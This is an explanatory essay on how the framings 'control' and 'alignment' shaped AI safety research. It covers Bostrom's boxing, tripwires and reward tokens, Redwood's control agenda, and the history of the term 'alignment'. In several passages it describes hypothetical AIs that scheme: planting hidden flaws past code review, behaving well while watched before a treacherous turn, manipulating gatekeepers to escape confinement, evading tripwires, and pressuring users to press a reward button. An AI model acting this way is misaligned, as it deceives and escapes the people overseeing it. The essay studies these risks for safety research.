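# Control and Alignment: How Two Framings of AI Safety Shaped Its Research

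## What do "control" and "alignment" mean in AI safety?

AI safety is the field of research that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Since the mid-2010s, its researchers have described their central problem in two main ways. One is control, or how to stop an AI system from doing damage even if it turns out to be hostile. The other is alignment, or how to build a system that has the right goals to begin with. The meanings of both words have changed over time, so "AI control" in a 2016 text may mean something quite different from "AI control" in a 2026 text.

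Software companies face both problems in their daily work. In April 2026 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, put AI's share of the company's new code at 75%, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*. Google's engineers still have to approve that code. Suppose a company hands more of the job to an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision. The agent rewrites part of the login system, and an engineer with forty other changes to read that day looks it over and approves it. The company needs to know whether the agent would ever try to slip in a hidden flaw, and whether it could get one past the engineer if it tried.

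The reviewer may itself be an AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI developers now use their internal models throughout their organisations, including to build new models and to automate safety evaluation and oversight.

Much of the work on AI catastrophe is alignment work, which tries to ensure that AIs don't want to take over the world. AI control tries to ensure that they couldn't, even if they were trying. *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt* (2024), an episode of the podcast AXRP with two researchers from the nonprofit Redwood Research, draws this distinction.

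Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* treats alignment and control as separate lines of defence, so a hostile model causes a catastrophe only if both fail. The risk is the chance that the model is hostile multiplied by the chance that the safeguards fail against a hostile model. If each were, for illustration, one in ten, the risk would be one in a hundred. The company developing the model has to estimate how likely the safeguards are to fail when the model is actively trying to get past them, because a review process that catches nine in ten of an honest agent's bugs may do much worse against an agent that hides them.

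### Four senses of "control"

The broadest sense of "control" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a chapter on "the control problem", the whole problem of getting good outcomes from an AI more capable than its makers. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, splits this into two problems of delegation. The first is getting the developers to do what their sponsor wants, a problem familiar to any employer. The second, which is new, is getting the AI to do what the developers want.

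Bostrom divides solutions to the control problem into two kinds. Capability control limits what the AI can do, for example by isolating it from the outside world. Motivation selection shapes what it wants to do. In his usage, a researcher who builds an AI with good motives has solved the control problem without using capability control. As the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, summarises the argument, developers would have to put either kind of solution in place before the AI became superintelligent, because afterwards it could have a decisive advantage over them.

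Since late 2023, "AI control" has also been the name of a research agenda started by Redwood Research. By Redwood's definition, safeguards control a model that may be hostile if the model cannot find and carry out a way around them with more than a small probability of an unacceptable outcome. Limiting the model's access is one way to achieve this, so the agenda descends from capability control. It is narrower than Bostrom's problem, since Redwood expects the approach to work for the first AIs useful enough to transform safety research but not for arbitrarily powerful ones. The textbook of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes control as dealing with the consequences after an AI's preferences have diverged from people's. This is right about the logic but a little misleading about the timing, since the safeguards have to be in place beforehand.

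Engineers had the word long before any of this. In engineering, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* explains, control means regulating a running system so that it behaves as desired despite disturbances and uncertainty, often through a feedback loop. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a target and switches the heating on or off. Control theory is the mathematics of such loops, and Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that alignment research should use it, because so much of that research consists of observations about particular models that do not generalise. Perrier gives a toy model of training:

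*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − *u*ₜ + *ξ*ₜ

*y*ₜ = *c*ᵀ*w*ₜ + *v*ₜ

Here *w*ₜ is the list of numbers that make up the AI model at step *t*, *u*ₜ is the correction that the training process applies, and *ξ*ₜ is random noise. The second line computes a score *y*ₜ, such as how toxic the model's answers are, by weighting the model's numbers with a known list *c* and adding measurement noise *v*ₜ. The controller chooses the corrections to keep the score close to a target.

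The toy model is linear and real language models are not, which Perrier acknowledges by calling it the simplest stand-in. The model's disturbance matters more for the meaning of "control", because it is random noise, whereas a hostile coding agent would look for flaws that the score misses. Control theory has a game-theoretic branch that deals with opponents, which Perrier recommends, but the ordinary engineering sense of "control" doesn't involve an opponent.

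Official documents switch between these meanings. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, a definition broad enough to cover a thermostat. The Singapore document's chapter on control starts with the engineering sense and, a page or two later, discusses systems that may try to undermine the people overseeing them. Older texts need even more careful reading. In *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2016) used "AI control" for the work of getting AI systems to try to do the right thing, which most researchers would now call alignment.

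### Three senses of "alignment"

Value alignment means making an AI's objectives match human values. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence credits the phrase "value alignment problem" to the computer scientist Stuart Russell and explains it as the problem of giving AI systems the goals or "values" they need for things to turn out well from a human point of view. This standard is demanding because someone has to work out what human values are, or at least how an AI could learn them, and people disagree about values.

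Christiano proposed a narrower definition of alignment in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018). An AI is aligned with an operator H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This is intent alignment, and it concerns only the AI's motives. In Christiano's example, an AI goes out to buy apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. The AI is still aligned because it was trying to get what the operator wanted. More knowledge would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one.

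The coding agent shows how much the two standards can differ. An agent that deletes the wrong database because it misread an instruction is still aligned in Christiano's sense, even though it harmed its operator. An agent that builds a tool for defrauding pensioners because its operator wants one is also aligned with that operator, though few people would say that it has good values.

Christiano concedes that the definition is "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine. It can't simply mean doing whatever training rewarded. Christiano points out that evolution optimised humans for leaving descendants, but it would be wrong to say that this is what humans are trying to do. "What H wants" is even harder to define.

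In its loose sense, alignment covers all technical work on making advanced AI turn out well. *AI alignment*, an entry on the wiki Arbital, calls it the "overarching research topic" of developing advanced machine intelligence so that running it produces good outcomes. The UK's AI Security Institute also uses the word this way in its grant programme, the Alignment Project. Its *Our priority research areas* invites proposals on two challenges: how to design AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions, and how to prevent such actions even when the systems may attempt them. The second challenge is the control question, so alignment in this sense includes control.

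Most of these meanings can be told apart by asking which of two kinds of work each term covers: sealing an AI off from the outside world or changing what the AI wants.

| Term | Sealing the AI off | Changing what the AI wants |
|---|---|---|
| Control problem (Bostrom) | Yes | Yes |
| Capability control | Yes | No |
| AI control (the agenda since 2023) | Yes, if the seal holds against an AI that tries to break it | No |
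| Control theory, as Perrier applies it to AI | Yes | Yes |
| Value alignment | No | Yes, if it brings the AI closer to human values |
| Intent alignment | No | Yes, if the AI ends up trying to do what its operator wants |
| Alignment in the loose sense | Yes | Yes |

Bostrom's "control problem" and the loose sense of "alignment" are in practice two names for much the same field.

### Other terms

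Misalignment is a system's pursuit of goals that its developers or users did not intend. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes degrees of misalignment, from models that exploit a loophole or conceal information to serve an objective to models with a lasting goal that is incompatible with human safety. Experiments have shown models exploiting loopholes and taking harmful actions, but according to CSIS, they have not shown that any leading model in public use has a lasting malign goal.

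An AI is scheming if it hides its misaligned goals so that it can pursue them later. Redwood Research uses the word more narrowly, for models that choose their actions to raise their chances of eventually seizing power. A scheming coding agent would write clean code for months while people were watching it closely, so a good record is only weak evidence that an agent isn't scheming.

Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let people correct it, change it or switch it off. An agent with somewhat wrong goals could still be corrigible, and its developers would then have a chance to fix those goals.

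In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and training adjusts the model to produce more of what they preferred. The method depends on the raters being able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge AI work that is too hard or too plentiful to check directly. For instance, researchers have tried giving a weaker overseer more computing power, or having two strong systems debate in front of it. Such methods can serve alignment by providing better feedback for training, and control by catching bad actions by a model in use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* classifies them as control and warns that developers could use them to push AI capabilities beyond what people can reliably monitor.

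### What a framing is

A framing is a way of stating a problem that determines what counts as the danger, as evidence and as a solution. Two groups of researchers can agree on every fact about the coding agent and still frame the problem differently, and they will then work on different things.

Suppose a team deliberately trains an agent to plant flaws in code, and a new review process catches nearly all of them. A researcher who thinks in terms of control would call this progress, but one who thinks in terms of alignment would see very little change, since the agent is as hostile as before. Now suppose a new training method halves how often an agent tries to plant flaws. The alignment researcher would consider this result worth publishing, but the control researcher would have roughly the same work to do, having assumed from the start that the agent may be trying.

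A framing also affects which questions people think to ask. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of work on existential risk from AI, researchers in the 2000s began to model AI systems as rational agents that act to maximise expected value, and used that model to identify many potential problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) instead started from accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design, and listed five practical research problems. Accidents have causes that researchers can find and remove, but they involve no plan, so a list of accident problems gives nobody a reason to ask how an AI might deliberately get around its safeguards.

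Researchers have chosen their words with such effects in mind. The Arbital entry on *AI alignment* objects that "control problem" can sound adversarial, as if the AI were already pointed in the wrong direction and its builders had to fight it. The entry argues that pointing an AI in a good direction ought to be part of building one, just as making a bridge stay up is part of building a bridge and not a separate theory of "bridge safety". Redwood Research complained, on the other hand, that researchers who conflated alignment and control paid too little attention to control. Redwood was launching a control agenda at the time, so it had an interest in making this argument. It also conceded that many projects labeled alignment were highly relevant to control, which suggests that the labels never matched the work very closely.

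That mismatch makes it hard to show that a framing caused anything. Researchers may adopt a new word and then change what they study. Or they may change what they study first, because the models or the funding have changed, and then look for a word to describe it. Either way, the vocabulary and the research shift at about the same time, so distinguishing these cases requires knowing the order of events and having some idea of what else was changing.

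### Timeline

- **2014:** Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, with its chapter on the control problem.
- **November 2014:** Stuart Russell writes of the "value alignment problem".
- **June 2016:** Amodei and colleagues publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.
- **April 2018:** Paul Christiano defines alignment as an AI's trying to do what its operator wants.
- **December 2023:** Researchers at Redwood Research publish their first paper on AI control.
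- **July 2025:** UK AISI launches the Alignment Project with over £15 million in funding.

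## What did the first writing on controlling AI propose?

In 1951 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, suggested that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes this remark and Turing's view that humans should feel greatly humbled even if it worked. An off switch is about the simplest form of capability control. Over the next sixty years, a few mathematicians, engineers and philosophers worked out why it might fail and what might work better.

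### From the off switch to the sealed box

One difficulty is knowing when to use the switch. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), argued that a machine may act so much faster than its operators can follow that their criticism arrives long after it could help. He compared the operators to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stay upright because their bodies do not tell them what position they are in. Similarly, even with a working switch, a machine's operators "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Wiener's example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt, with a warehouse full of unsaleable bottles, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

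Wiener disputed the common belief at the time that a machine could do only what its makers had put into it, and that they could therefore always interfere with it. He pointed to draughts programs that learned from the record of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, these programs were clearly better than the people who had programmed them.

Wiener concluded that if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it is running, they should be quite sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. This is an argument for what researchers now call alignment, and Wiener made it without imagining a hostile machine. But he thought complete intelligence was incompatible with complete subservience, and gave the example of a clever Greek slave, who must often have dominated a less intelligent Roman master.

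In a 1965 paper, the British statistician I. J. Good explained how the gap between people and machines might become very large. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is a little circular, because the machine would have to be docile before it told people how to keep it that way.

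The engineer Eric Drexler was more hopeful about confinement. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described a sealed laboratory for experiments in nanotechnology, the building of devices from individual molecules. The Foresight Institute explains that a centimetre of wall around a device a thousandth of a millimetre across is like a wall kilometres thick around a person. Drexler also thought that people could confine superhuman AIs, examine their results and use them safely. But a wall is much less help with an AI, because an AI produces information that its keepers want to receive.

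Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made roughly this objection in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), calling confinement "intrinsically impractical." He asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. If a master took one minute to consider a message, the prisoner would have nearly two years to plan the next one. Vinge had little doubt that, over some years of their own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

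The thought experiment settles less than Vinge suggests, because extra time to think does not provide extra facts about the guards, who decide how many questions to ask and which advice to follow. Vinge also doubted that speed alone would produce much insight, since a dog's mind would not become a human one after a thousand years of thinking. He expected real superintelligence to differ from human intelligence in quality as well as speed, which would make confinement even harder, though nobody could say by how much.

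Drexler also suggested building rules into the AI's mind. Vinge replied that rules strict enough to be safe would make the AI clearly less able than AIs without them, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous kind. This objection applies to any safety measure that reduces performance, and it does not depend on the AI escaping.

### Oracles and leaks

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had objected in 2001 to thinking about AI in adversarial terms at all, ran role-plays in the early 2000s in which one person played an AI in a box and another played the gatekeeper who could let it out. Both players were human, so the results are poor evidence about machines.

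Academic papers on containment followed around 2010. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed in *The Singularity* (2010) that developers should run AIs inside simulated worlds and study their behavior before letting them into the real one. He called the ideal version a "leakproof" singularity and admitted that it was impossible, or at least pointless, because nobody can observe the AI if no information leaves the simulation.

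*Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, treated the containment of AI as a harder case of an existing problem in computer security. Since the 1970s, researchers in that field had studied how to stop a program from passing its users' data to outsiders through unauthorised channels. The comparison was useful because it gave AI containment an existing literature and a concrete goal. In the older problem, though, the program is usually no cleverer than the people who inspect it.

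*Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, studied an Oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions. The paper found even this narrow approach very challenging. Physical barriers were worth having in every case but could not ensure safety, and the paper warned against naively relying on a simulated world of the kind Chalmers had proposed. Controlling the AI's motives looked promising but required a better understanding of how such motives work. The paper still concluded that an oracle is safer than an unrestricted AI, because containing it and getting accurate answers from it are strictly simpler problems than making a general AI safe, and an oracle's keepers have more tools available.

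### Bostrom's chapter on the control problem

Bostrom brought these ideas together in chapter 9 of *Superintelligence*. He starts from what economists call a principal-agent problem. One party (the principal) hires another (the agent) to act on its behalf, and trouble arises because the two have different interests and the agent knows more than the principal. The IEET's summary of the chapter, by the legal scholar John Danaher, gives the example of someone who hires an agent to find a house. The agent wants the fee and will not have to live in the house, and only the agent knows how many houses it visited.

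Both delegation problems in an AI project have this structure. Sponsors can manage developers with familiar remedies such as oversight or a share of the profits, but Bostrom thinks these remedies may fail when developers try to manage an AI.

The most obvious of these remedies is to watch how the AI behaves and extend trust gradually, as an employer might with a new employee. This can fail if the AI has goals its developers would not accept and understands that they would change it or shut it down if they found out. Its best plan is then to behave well while it is weak and pursue its own goals once nobody can stop it. Bostrom calls this change a "treacherous turn", and it is the idea behind what researchers now call scheming.

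Bostrom therefore looks for methods that do not depend on trusting the AI's record. He sorts the methods that limit what the AI can do into four groups.

**Boxing** aims to limit the AI's contact with the world. Physical boxing removes things like robotic arms and blocks radio signals. Bostrom thinks it is simple and sensible, but worries that it may have weak points nobody has thought of and so give people a false sense of security. It also makes the AI less useful, which sponsors may not tolerate. Informational boxing restricts what the AI can learn and communicate, at the extreme allowing it only to type "yes" or "no". Its weak point is the human gatekeeper, whom a clever AI might manipulate. Bostrom argues that any interaction with a person compromises the isolation.

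**Incentive methods** leave the AI able to cause harm but try to make cooperation its best choice. Bostrom's most detailed proposal is an AI whose final goal is to receive secret strings of numbers, or reward tokens, which its keepers hand out one at a time and destroy if it ever tries to seize them. The first token gives the AI 99% of all the satisfaction, or utility, it could ever have. The second gives 99% of what remains, and so on. If 1 is the maximum utility, the token in position *k* is worth

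0.99 × 0.01^(*k*−1)

so the second is worth 0.0099 and all the tokens after the first add up to only 0.01. Bostrom supposes that an AI which cooperates runs less than a 1% risk of losing the next token, and that one which defects runs a risk of at least 2%. Assume also that a lost token is gone for good and that later tokens keep their values. An AI that always cooperates can then expect more than 0.99. An AI that defects now can expect at most

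0.98 × 0.99 + 0.01 = 0.9802

even if defecting guarantees it every later token. World domination would be worth very little to such an AI, because nearly everything it wants is in the next delivery.

The result also depends heavily on the AI's estimate of the risk. If it thought defecting carried only a 0.5% chance of losing the next token, the upper limit would rise to about 0.995 and defecting could be the better choice. Another of Bostrom's doubts is that the AI might take dangerous precautions because it distrusts the people who hold the tokens, or fears that they will fall ill, lose power or make a mistake. People might be unable to tell whether the AI's work was good for them. An AI that suspected it was in a simulation might reason in ways nobody had planned for. Bostrom also discusses this suspicion as a potential safeguard, since the AI might behave in whatever way it thought the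 simulators would reward.

Danaher finds this category confusing, with some reason. If designers make an AI that wants only tokens, they have chosen its motives, so the proposal is partly motivation selection.

**Stunting** makes the AI less capable by giving it slow hardware, little memory or a narrow range of data. Developers would have to stunt the AI enough that it couldn't overcome the handicap, but not so much that it became ordinary, unintelligent software. Restricting the data may not help much, because a superintelligence shown only facts about the chemistry of peptides, for example, could perhaps infer a great deal about the rest of the world from them.

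**Tripwires** are tests that shut the project down if they detect signs of danger. These signs can include attempts to get out of the box, a sudden growth in ability, or suspicious changes in the AI's internal processing, such as how it represents its goals. Developers can run the tests without the AI's knowledge and give it tempting opportunities to misbehave. Bostrom thinks tripwires are useful, especially during development and in combination with other methods. But he worries that an advanced AI might get round them, and that developers could grow impatient with repeated shutdowns and weaken the tripwires.

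### Methods for choosing an AI's motives

The other half of Bostrom's division is motivation selection. Danaher summarises its methods in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014).

Direct specification means writing the right rules or values into the AI. The best-known example is the laws in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Because people come to harm all the time, a powerful robot might decide that the safest course is to put everyone into a coma. Programmers could add an exception for comas, but they cannot foresee every case, any more than the drafters of human laws can. Danaher adds that every known moral rule has counterexamples. Intuition stops humans from following a rule that would have them kill one patient and use the organs to save five, but an AI may lack that intuition.

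In Bostrom's second and less ambitious method, domesticity, developers would try to give the AI motives to act only on a small scale and within a narrow context. The standard example is an oracle whose only goal is to answer questions correctly, but even that goal could lead it to acquire vast resources to be more certain of its answers. The AI would also need to share its developers' idea of what counts as a small effect.

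Under indirect normativity, developers would give the AI a procedure for working out what to value. For example, the AI might aim for whatever people would have wished it to achieve if they had thought about it long and hard. Nobody then has to write down the values themselves, but a slightly wrong procedure could have terrible results. Augmentation avoids having to specify values by starting with a mind that already has decent ones, most obviously a human being, and making it more intelligent. The process might magnify the person's flaws or corrupt their good qualities, and it doesn't help anyone building an AI from scratch.

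Danaher's objections to these methods differ in kind from most of Bostrom's doubts about boxes and tripwires. A badly written law would fail even if the AI followed it in good faith, because the mistake is in the law, whereas a box fails because the AI inside is trying to escape. The oracle belongs to both categories, as an AI with modest goals and as one in a confined environment, which suggests that developers could combine the two kinds of protection.

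### Was capability control only a stopgap?

Many readers took from this literature that containment could buy time but could not be a lasting solution. The argument, put together from Vinge, Bostrom and the notes of Bostrom's readers, goes like this:

1. To be useful, an AI must affect the world, if only through its answers.
2. An AI much smarter than its keepers will find a way to turn that influence into an escape.
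3. While one developer keeps an AI contained, other developers are free to build uncontained ones.

So containment only postpones the day when safety depends on what AIs want.

As Chalmers saw, a useful AI can hardly avoid having some effect, but some effects require much more trust than others. Suppose an AI outputs only a mathematical proof, and a simple program checks every step. Mathematicians can then accept the theorem without trusting the AI. Advice on running an economy is much riskier, because people may have no way to check it except by following it. Chalmers's premise therefore counts more heavily against a general adviser than against an AI that does a few checkable jobs.

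The claim about escape depends most on the adversary being far above human ability. Vinge's prisoner thinks a million times faster than its guards, and Bostrom's box has to hold a superintelligence. Some critics rejected the claim. *Superintelligence 13*, the notes that the researcher Katja Grace wrote for a reading group in December 2014, quote the science writer Brian Clegg, who thought that people could cut the power, at the power station if necessary. The technology writer Kevin Kelly saw this as an engineering problem and thought that people would change the algorithms if AIs made decisions that people regretted. Wiener had already answered part of this, since a switch does not help an operator who does not know that anything is wrong. Still, Clegg and Kelly may well be right about an AI that its operators can understand and keep up with.

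An AI can find a gap in the defences around it without being superintelligent. In 2026 several OpenAI agents gained access to the internet during a series of cyberattacks, but people noticed and could respond. The stopgap argument depends on the stronger claim that an AI will find gaps faster than people can close them, or that one gap will be enough. That is plausible for an AI as far above humans as Vinge and Bostrom imagined, but the argument gives no reason to believe it of an AI near human level, the kind for which later researchers revived the idea of control.

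Even a perfect box would not stop other developers from building an unconstrained AI. Grace wrote that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem merely to stall a superintelligence, leaving it "to be overtaken by some other unconstrained AI" as soon as someone is less careful. She compared these methods to slowing down AI research, which helps while people look for better solutions. A political scientist in the reading group's discussion complained that other participants kept writing about what "we" should do, as if there were no rival states or competing agencies. The papers of 2010 to 2012 contained little about this problem and dealt mostly with whether the box would hold.

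Competition is a problem for alignment too, if aligned AIs cost more or work less well. But developers could let an aligned superintelligence act freely, perhaps including against dangerous rivals, whereas a contained one could give only the help its keepers dared to accept. This argument again assumes that a single AI could pull far ahead of everything else. The economist Robin Hanson, whose view Grace also reports, expected many AIs living under shared institutions. He argued that people trust their neighbours because institutions keep the peace, even without being confident that the neighbours share their values, and that the same could be true of AIs.

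Even if all three premises are true, the value of a delay depends on how people can use it. Grace suspected that the case against capability control was "too pessimistic". A controlled AI might be almost as useful as an uncontrolled one that shared its keepers' goals, or at least help them reach a more stable situation.

### Research without experiments

The work that followed was mostly conceptual. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) returned to his question from the 1980s and explored ways to safely access a superintelligence's problem-solving abilities. Other proposals refined the oracle. In one design, the oracle chooses its answers as if nobody would ever read them, which is meant to remove any reason to manipulate the reader. In another, it can send only a limited amount of information. Paul Christiano described a way to use cryptography to stop an AI from interacting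 with its surroundings, and a way to get an unfriendly AI to solve certain kinds of problems safely.

Few of these ideas led to experiments, most obviously because nobody had an AI that needed containing. The ideas also assumed an adversary far above human ability, and testing a box on the software of 2012 would have shown almost nothing about whether it could hold a superintelligence. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had been more optimistic about research. They noted that methods for controlling AI, unlike real-world methods of control, had not gone through long theoretical analysis or practical refinement, and they expected that a relatively small effort could bring much progress.

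Grace's notes ended with a list of projects for readers who wanted to study the subject further. They included working out whether a cryptographic box was possible and investigating AIs that care very little about the distant future. Another was "Devise uses for a malicious but constrained AI," which is close to the problem Redwood Research took up nine years later.

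## How did "alignment" replace "control" as the name of the problem?

Thirteen years before Bostrom's book, Yudkowsky (2001) argued in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* that people who set out to control an AI had misunderstood the job. He wrote it for the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and probably did more than any other organisation to make "alignment" the name of the field. His own term then was "Friendly AI", meaning AI that makes and acts on real-world plans in ways that benefit people and do not harm them.

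### The case against an adversarial attitude

Yudkowsky distinguished two kinds of story about wishes that go wrong. In one, a djinn resents taking orders and twists the wording of a wish to suit itself. In the other, a golem bears no grudge but misunderstands its orders and polishes the dishes until they are as thin as paper. He thought Hollywood had taught people to worry about the djinn. They imagined AIs as slaves who might revolt or allies who might betray them, and they turned to the precautions they would take against a person they distrusted.

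Yudkowsky objected that such precautions come too late, because layers of safeguards deal with things that happen long after an AI has begun to go wrong. He wrote, "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." He expected AIs to improve far beyond the human level, perhaps very quickly, so he thought it prudent to assume that nobody could constrain one by force. Any solution that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false might work well for a while but would "fail utterly in the long term". In terms of Redwood's multiplication, he put the chance that safeguards fail against a hostile AI at one, so the only useful work was to reduce the chance of hostility.

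Yudkowsky was optimistic about reducing that chance because he saw selfishness as an evolved trait. Natural selection acted mainly on individuals, so human goals revolve around an "I". An AI has no such history, and would have self-centred goals only if something added them. He asked readers to imagine punching a young AI in the nose. The AI would need extra mental effort to work out that it was the target. It might learn to hit back when that served its other goals, but it would have no separate desire for revenge, so its programmers would not have to suppress a rebellion. He agreed with the pessimists that trying to keep a truly selfish mind enslaved would be hopeless.

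His alternative was "unity of will". Programmers would try to build into the AI whatever generates their own wishes, or better, whatever would generate those of an idealised, altruistic person, instead of giving it orders. He joked that a programmer who began to think in terms of "controlling" the AI would lose their licence. Programmers would still build safeguards, but of a kind the AI would endorse. For example, radiation could flip a bit in the AI's memory and produce a mind that the present AI would itself consider unfriendly, so a friendly AI would have its own reason to help guard against such errors.

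The point about evolution is a good reason to doubt that an AI would spontaneously resent its makers, but a weaker reason to expect no conflict. An AI could make Bostrom's treacherous turn without resentment, simply to protect slightly wrong goals. Yudkowsky's own account of hitting back allows for this, since his AI does whatever serves its goals. He was also thinking of an AI whose goals programmers would design. Today's language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, much of it about revenge and betrayal, and may pick up human habits that no programmer chose.

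### Who first spoke of "alignment"?

The phrase "value alignment" appeared in AI research a year later. In *User-agent value alignment*, Shapiro and Schachter (2002) began with the principal-agent problem, as Bostrom later did. Their principal is a user and their agent is technology that can perceive and do only a few things, so the two do not see the task in the same terms. They identified conditions necessary for trust between the two and showed how to create them, proving that this is always possible. The designer of a machine can choose its preferences, whereas an employer has to work with those an employee already has. The idea was good, but hardly anyone took it up, and by one later count the paper had 18 citations.

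The phrase caught on after Stuart Russell used it. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, was replying to a debate about "the myth of AI" on the website Edge. He set aside conscious or evil machines and worried about machines that make very good decisions in pursuit of the wrong objective. If an objective depends on only some of the things that an AI can affect, the AI will often push the others to extremes. Suppose that an AI divides a budget of 100 between roads (*r*) and parks (*p*), and that its designers remembered to mention only roads:

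maximise *r*, subject to *r* + *p* = 100

The best solution is *r* = 100 and *p* = 0. The AI's objective doesn't penalize parks, but every pound spent on them is a pound not spent on roads. Russell added that any sufficiently capable system would try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help with its task. Yudkowsky's argument about evolution doesn't rule out this practical motive for conflict.

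Russell wanted the field to stop pursuing pure intelligence and build intelligence "provably aligned with human values". He called the difficulty the value alignment problem, and thought researchers would have to solve it even for fairly unintelligent systems. The same argument appears in an answer published on Edge, where the examples are domestic robots and self-driving cars that will need to share much of the human value system. Russell compared the problem to containment in nuclear fusion, which is simply part of fusion research, to argue that everyone who builds AI should work on it. The comparison looks odd now because "alignment" later came to exclude containment.

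MIRI changed its vocabulary at almost the same time. It used "Friendly AI" in drafts of its research agenda from 23 October 2014, and "aligned AI" by 20 November. Russell's essay appeared between those dates, on 14 November, but it cannot fully explain the change because MIRI's earlier drafts had already used phrases such as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers". The finished agenda called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals".

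The people involved remember the origin differently. A member of MIRI's staff recalled that Russell suggested the term to the institute in 2014, before anyone used it in public. Someone else recalled Yudkowsky crediting Russell with the name "value alignment problem", and also remembered Yudkowsky asking on Facebook for a good word for the field. But when the host of an event later asked Russell, he said he had not coined the name. These accounts can be partly reconciled. Russell could have passed on a phrase he did not invent, and he used "value alignment problem" for one problem, while MIRI used "alignment" for a whole field. It is unknown whether Russell had seen the 2002 paper.

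MIRI left out the word "value" because its staff did not want people to think that learning human values was the entire problem. They also found "value alignment" confusing, because it can suggest that people and machines each have values and must compromise. People misunderstood Russell's use of the word too. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he answers the complaint that scientists like him have no right to decide which human values a machine should hold. He had meant "value" in the economist's sense, in which a pizza has value, and he now thinks it best to talk about preferences.

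In his March 2015 entry *AI alignment*, Yudkowsky explains that the word is supposed to suggest pointing an AI in a direction, as engineers have to point a rocket once they have built it. He also objects that "control problem" sounds adversarial, a milder version of what he had written in 2001. Rob Bensinger of MIRI preferred "alignment" partly because he wanted a term that kept attention on engineering, so that people could discuss technical questions without feeling pressure to debate bad actors or moral philosophy. He thought "AI safety" and "beneficial AI" did this badly because people commonly used them to cover misuse as well.

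### Christiano changes his terms

Paul Christiano was still writing about "AI control" in 2016. His blog on the subject, described on an old page titled *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, offered speculations on the design of "safe, efficient AI systems". An early post, preserved as Arbital's *Scalable AI control*, defines the problem as getting AI systems to do what people want, to the best of the systems' abilities. Christiano proposed to measure success by how much better AI systems are at pursuing other values than at contributing to human ones, with a smaller gap meaning greater success.

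Christiano wanted methods that would keep this gap small as AI improved, and gave examples of methods that would not. One was training an AI by having the user press a reward button whenever it does well. Once the AI is a better party planner than the user, it will learn to produce plans that look good to the user, which may not be the plans that lead to good parties. A more powerful AI might manipulate or threaten the user to get the button pressed. Another was training a car to copy human drivers. The car would never drive much better than a person, and would even copy the delay before a person reacts to brake lights. Christiano guessed that doing nothing would be fine, because people would learn to build AIs that do what they want by the time they could build AIs that do anything. He worked on the problem in case he was wrong.

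MIRI's machine learning agenda (Taylor et al., 2016) repeats Christiano's point about the gap, but refers to techniques that "align" systems with their designers' intentions. Two groups were thus describing much the same research in different words. The agenda also calls a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system not knowing a fact it could discover, or not thinking of some strategy. Yudkowsky had stated almost the same rule in 2001. Containing a hostile AI nearly always depends on the AI not thinking of something, so the rule counted against containment whether the field was called control or alignment.

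In November 2016 Christiano treated safety, control and value alignment as increasingly specific problems. He used "value alignment" to mean understanding how to build systems that share human preferences, which included clarifying what those preferences are.

Christiano changed his terms in 2017, after an email discussion among about a dozen people who often used the word "alignment". Bensinger started the discussion by proposing that "AI alignment" should be a synonym for Bostrom's "control problem". He later clarified that he meant only the second of Bostrom's two delegation problems, the one between developers and their AI. Christiano had no strong feelings about terminology, but several people had told him they disliked "control problem". He sympathised and went along with the consensus. Sometime between 2016 and 2018, he renamed his blog *AI Alignment*.

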